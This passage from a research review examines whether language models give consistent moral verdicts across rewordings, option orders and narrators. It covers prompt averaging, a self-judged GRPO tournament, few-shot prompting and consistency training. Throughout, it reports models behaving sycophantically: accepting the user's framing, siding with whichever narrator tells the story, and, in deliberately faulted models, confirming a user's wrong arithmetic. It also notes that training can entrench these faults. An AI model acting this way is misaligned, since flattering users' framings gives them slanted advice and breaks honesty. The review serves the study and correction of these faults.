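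If the effects are equal and opposite, pooling correctly shows which way a model leans but can understate how strongly. In the earlier example with a stance of 0.4, the model endorsed the act 95% of the time under one wording and 73% under the other, an average of 84%. Without any pull, it would endorse the act 88% of the time. Huang found that such balanced averages ranked dilemmas much as the models' free-text choices did, with a median correlation of 0.87.

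### What an average can hide

Averaging verdicts across versions of a prompt cancels an effect only if the versions reverse it. Swapping the answer labels and their order doesn't remove the effect of verdict attachment, because the affirmative answer still endorses the same act. Also asking the opposite question cancels that effect, provided the two questions really are opposites. None of these swaps changes the story, so the effects of the narrator and of gain-loss wording remain. Languages have no opposites, so an average of English and Chinese verdicts depends on the choice of those two languages.

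An average can also suggest a coherent moral view that the model never shows in practice. Suppose a model compares three wrongs in two sets of questions:

| Judgment | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B is worse than C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 80% | 60% |

In the first set, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so its judgments form a cycle. In the second set, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Yet the averages rank A worst and C least bad.

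Wasson and colleagues found this problem in real models, all with reasoning off. They had 12 sets of comparisons for each of five models, covering six levels of severity and two presentation orders. They tested whether each set of choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, but when they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five averages did. In all four, physical harm ranked as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's average passed although none of its 12 individual sets did.

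The individual results were much less consistent than the average. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order of the options moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. Someone who asked Grok only one version of those questions could have received advice based on either ranking, and they could not have seen this from the average.

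## Training a model to argue moral cases

Instead of pooling answers over several wordings, developers could train the model itself. They could reward good moral reasoning and hope that steadier verdicts follow, or directly reward the model for giving the same verdict when only the wording changes. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, three researchers at Google DeepMind tried the first approach, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well.

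### A tournament against itself

The researchers trained Gemma-4 E4B, a small open model, with its thinking always on. The process had five steps:

1. A larger Gemma model extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. Its instructions gave the example of a man who steals bread for his sister's starving child.
2. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either of the two conflicting duties but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.
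3. The small model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. With five theories, this made 780 prompts.
4. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders and chose the better one, which took 56 comparisons per prompt. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
5. The training made the more successful arguments more likely and the less successful ones less likely.

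The last step is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The researchers converted the comparisons into a strength s for each argument, then penalised length:

r = s − 0.3 × (the argument's length above the group average, in standard deviations)

advantage = r − the average r of the other seven arguments

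An argument with a strength of 1.0 that is one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.3 for its length and scores 0.7. If the other seven arguments score −0.1 on average, its advantage is 0.8, so the training makes it more likely. The updates applied only to the visible argument, not to the thinking before it.

The reward did not depend on whether a verdict was right or whether it stayed the same when the options were reordered. Any gain in stability was a by-product of the training, as it may also have been in the models trained on mathematics that chose consistently between gambles.

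### Results on new cases

The researchers then tested the model on three benchmarks it had not trained on. They used MoralChoice to see whether reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdicts. ELEPHANT contains everyday requests for advice, including conflicts told once by each side. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
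|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips with option order, ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Verdict flips with option order, clear cases | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model's verdicts flipped half as often and its advice became more direct, but it understood fables slightly less well.

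Even the fall in flips may not mean that option order had less influence, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and the paper doesn't report how often answers flip when the order stays the same. A model that ignored the order but chose its preferred action only 92% of the time would still flip in about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). If training raised that 92% to 97%, the flip rate would drop to about 6%. The whole improvement could therefore come from the model choosing its preferred action more consistently.

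The size of the framing effect is also uncertain, because each model scored its own replies. The larger Gemma model scored 54.3% of the replies as accepting the user's framing before training and 58.6% after. Both scorers' figures rise after training, but their levels differ about tenfold. *FIGS* (2026) also points out that ELEPHANT's scoring records whether a reply accepts the framing, not whether accepting it was warranted. A reply may be right to accept, for example, a user's claim that a landlord wrongly kept their deposit.

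Siding with both narrators is a more direct sign of inconsistency. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that favouring both opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgments. However, a reader who thinks neither person did anything wrong can consistently clear both, so the ideal rate of siding with both may be above zero. Even so, training brought the model no closer to judging independently of the narrator.

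### Four examples instead of training

The untrained model had the lowest flip rate in the paper on ambiguous cases, 2.1%, when its prompt included four worked examples chosen to counter the weakness under test. The researchers also tried four random examples from the same benchmark.

| Measure | Trained model | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with option order, ambiguous cases | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
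| Flips with option order, clear cases | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Sides with the narrator whoever tells the story | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |

Each kind of example reduced these flips more than training did. As with the solved examples that Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the gain may come mostly from helping the model handle the answer format.

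However, the untrained model accepted the user's framing far more often when given targeted examples. It also called 32 of 587 clear scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples and 3 after training. With the examples, it recognised ambiguity more often in the ambiguous scenarios too, so some of its apparent stability may come from declining to choose, whichever order the options were in.

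The comparison also favours the prompt, because its examples came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, while the training dilemmas came from novels. The targeted examples differed between MoralChoice and ELEPHANT, so the experiment does not show that any single prompt would improve results on both. A prompt can beat this training on option order, but neither method improved the model on every measure.

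### Why a stable verdict can depend on a slanted story

A model's verdict can stay the same when the options are reordered and still depend on who tells the story. Suppose a man writes that his sister selfishly refused to lend him her car. A model that treats "selfishly" as fact will blame the sister, whichever option is listed first. If the sister writes instead that her reckless brother demanded the car, the same model will blame him.

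The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach a verdict, and that the easiest premise to use is the one in the prompt. Their training setup makes this plausible. Every dilemma presented its facts as settled, so the model gained little by questioning them. The model also judged all eight arguments against the same version of the story, so it could not notice that a different version would have led to a different verdict.

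The trained model's style fits the first part of this explanation. It used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" less often. Of the 101 features of style and content that the researchers tracked, words of obligation had the strongest link to the reward. The second part has less support, because the researchers did not track whether the model accepted the user's framing or test whether it did so more as it became more decisive.

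In the trained model, each additional 100 words of thinking was associated with 48% higher odds of accepting the user's framing. This association did not appear before training. In a variant where the reward also shaped the thinking, the model thought for longer on the advice posts (462 words against 343) and accepted the framing 5.8 percentage points more often. This is weak evidence that reasoning itself made the model accept the framing, because difficult posts could lead to both longer thinking and more acceptance, and the researchers trained each version only once. They did not test the model with thinking off.

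The model's moral verdicts were more stable after training, but its comparisons of arguments became less stable. When it judged pairs of arguments written by people, swapping their order reversed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training directly rewards a model for responding in the same way to prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as a quantity to minimise:

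loss = the average of d(f(x, version 1), f(x, version 2))

Here f is the model's response to question x, and d measures how much two responses differ. This objective is flawed on its own because a model that answers "permissible" to every question has a loss of zero.

One common method avoids this by taking the model's own answer to a neutral prompt and training it to give that answer when the prompt also contains a misleading hint. This works when one version is clearly neutral, but moral wordings often come in pairs where neither is, such as "200 will be saved" and "400 will die". Other methods reward agreement across a whole group of versions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does this for paraphrases of factual questions, and *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains a model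 to give the same answer when the options are reordered.

Consistency training can work on reasoning models. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) gave three models knowledge questions along with a user's wrong answer. With reasoning on, the models chose that answer 15.4% of the time before training and 8.1% after. The older method, which trains on answers collected in advance, lowered the rate only to 11.2%. In one printed example, a model trained with the older method reasoned about inflation until it justified the user's wrong answer.

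However, a model can learn to ignore hints without learning which ones to ignore. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four training methods on two small models that answered factual and reasoning questions directly. After training, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training usually had much less effect when the hint came after the answer options than when it came before the question, where it had been placed during training. One model seemed resistant to hints partly because it favoured the letter D, which it chose for 54% of questions without a hint.

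The loss of correct hints could matter a lot for moral advice, because a user's preference is sometimes a good reason. For example, an injured footballer's own preference can be a good reason for or against playing.

Consistency training can also strengthen an existing fault. Africa and Mani applied seven methods to models they had deliberately given faults, such as confirming a user's wrong arithmetic. Depending on the method, training reduced this kind of sycophancy in 12% to 42% of runs, and more often made it worse. They proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher. The self-judged tournament would carry the same risk if arguments that accepted the user's framing usually won.

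### Tests on moral and value questions

No published study appears to have trained a model specifically to give the same verdict on reworded moral dilemmas. The closest work concerns political topics and personal conflicts.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3-14B to treat matched topics from the left and right alike, for example by criticising socialism and capitalism with equal force. They used separate rewards for balance and helpfulness because a model rewarded only for balance can seem balanced by hedging on everything, while one rewarded only for helpfulness can seem helpful by adopting whatever slant a prompt has. The second behaviour resembles what happened in the DeepMind experiment.

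Training with both rewards raised the model's score for balance from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. On a separate test of whether it helped opposing political sides equally, its score rose from 82% to 98%. Before training, the model's choices about whose lives to save implied that the lives of every non-white group were worth substantially less than white lives. Training moved all these values much closer to equality.

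These results show that training can make value judgments more even-handed. But the paired prompts differ in subject as well as wording, and whether two subjects deserve equal treatment is itself a value judgment. The results don't show whether the model would give the same verdict if a single dilemma were reworded.

*Framing Matters* tested reworded dilemmas, but the researchers changed a model's internal activity while it ran instead of training it. Rewriting dilemmas to emphasise different values changed 33% to 43% of verdicts in three small models, compared with 12% to 14% for ordinary paraphrases. Some rewrites may have changed more than the presentation. For example, one turned a post with "harmful ideology" into "a contested idea".

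All three models became more sensitive to framing across the study's moral, medical, legal and social cases when asked to give a rationale before deciding. For Mistral 7B, the share of cases in which the decision and its probability stayed about the same fell from 65.4% to 25.9%. Steering the models' internal activity towards their own stated values, and away from patterns linked to framing, reduced the rate of flipped decisions from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral. The steering method also included a prompt telling the models to rely on core values.

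In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models not to side with whoever describes the conflict. For each conflict, the model lists the other people affected and writes several replies, some from their points of view. A frozen copy of the model then predicts which replies each person would reject. The training favours replies with no predicted rejections over replies with at least one.

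In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment, the rate at which models cleared both narrators of the same conflict fell from 62.9% to 26.6%, but it barely changed in the DeepMind experiment. The difference in rewards is a likely reason, because an argument could win the DeepMind tournament without addressing how the other person would tell the story. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also started from different models and trained them on the same kind of posts they used for testing. A model could also lower this rate by blaming everyone, so they separately counted how often it blamed both narrators.
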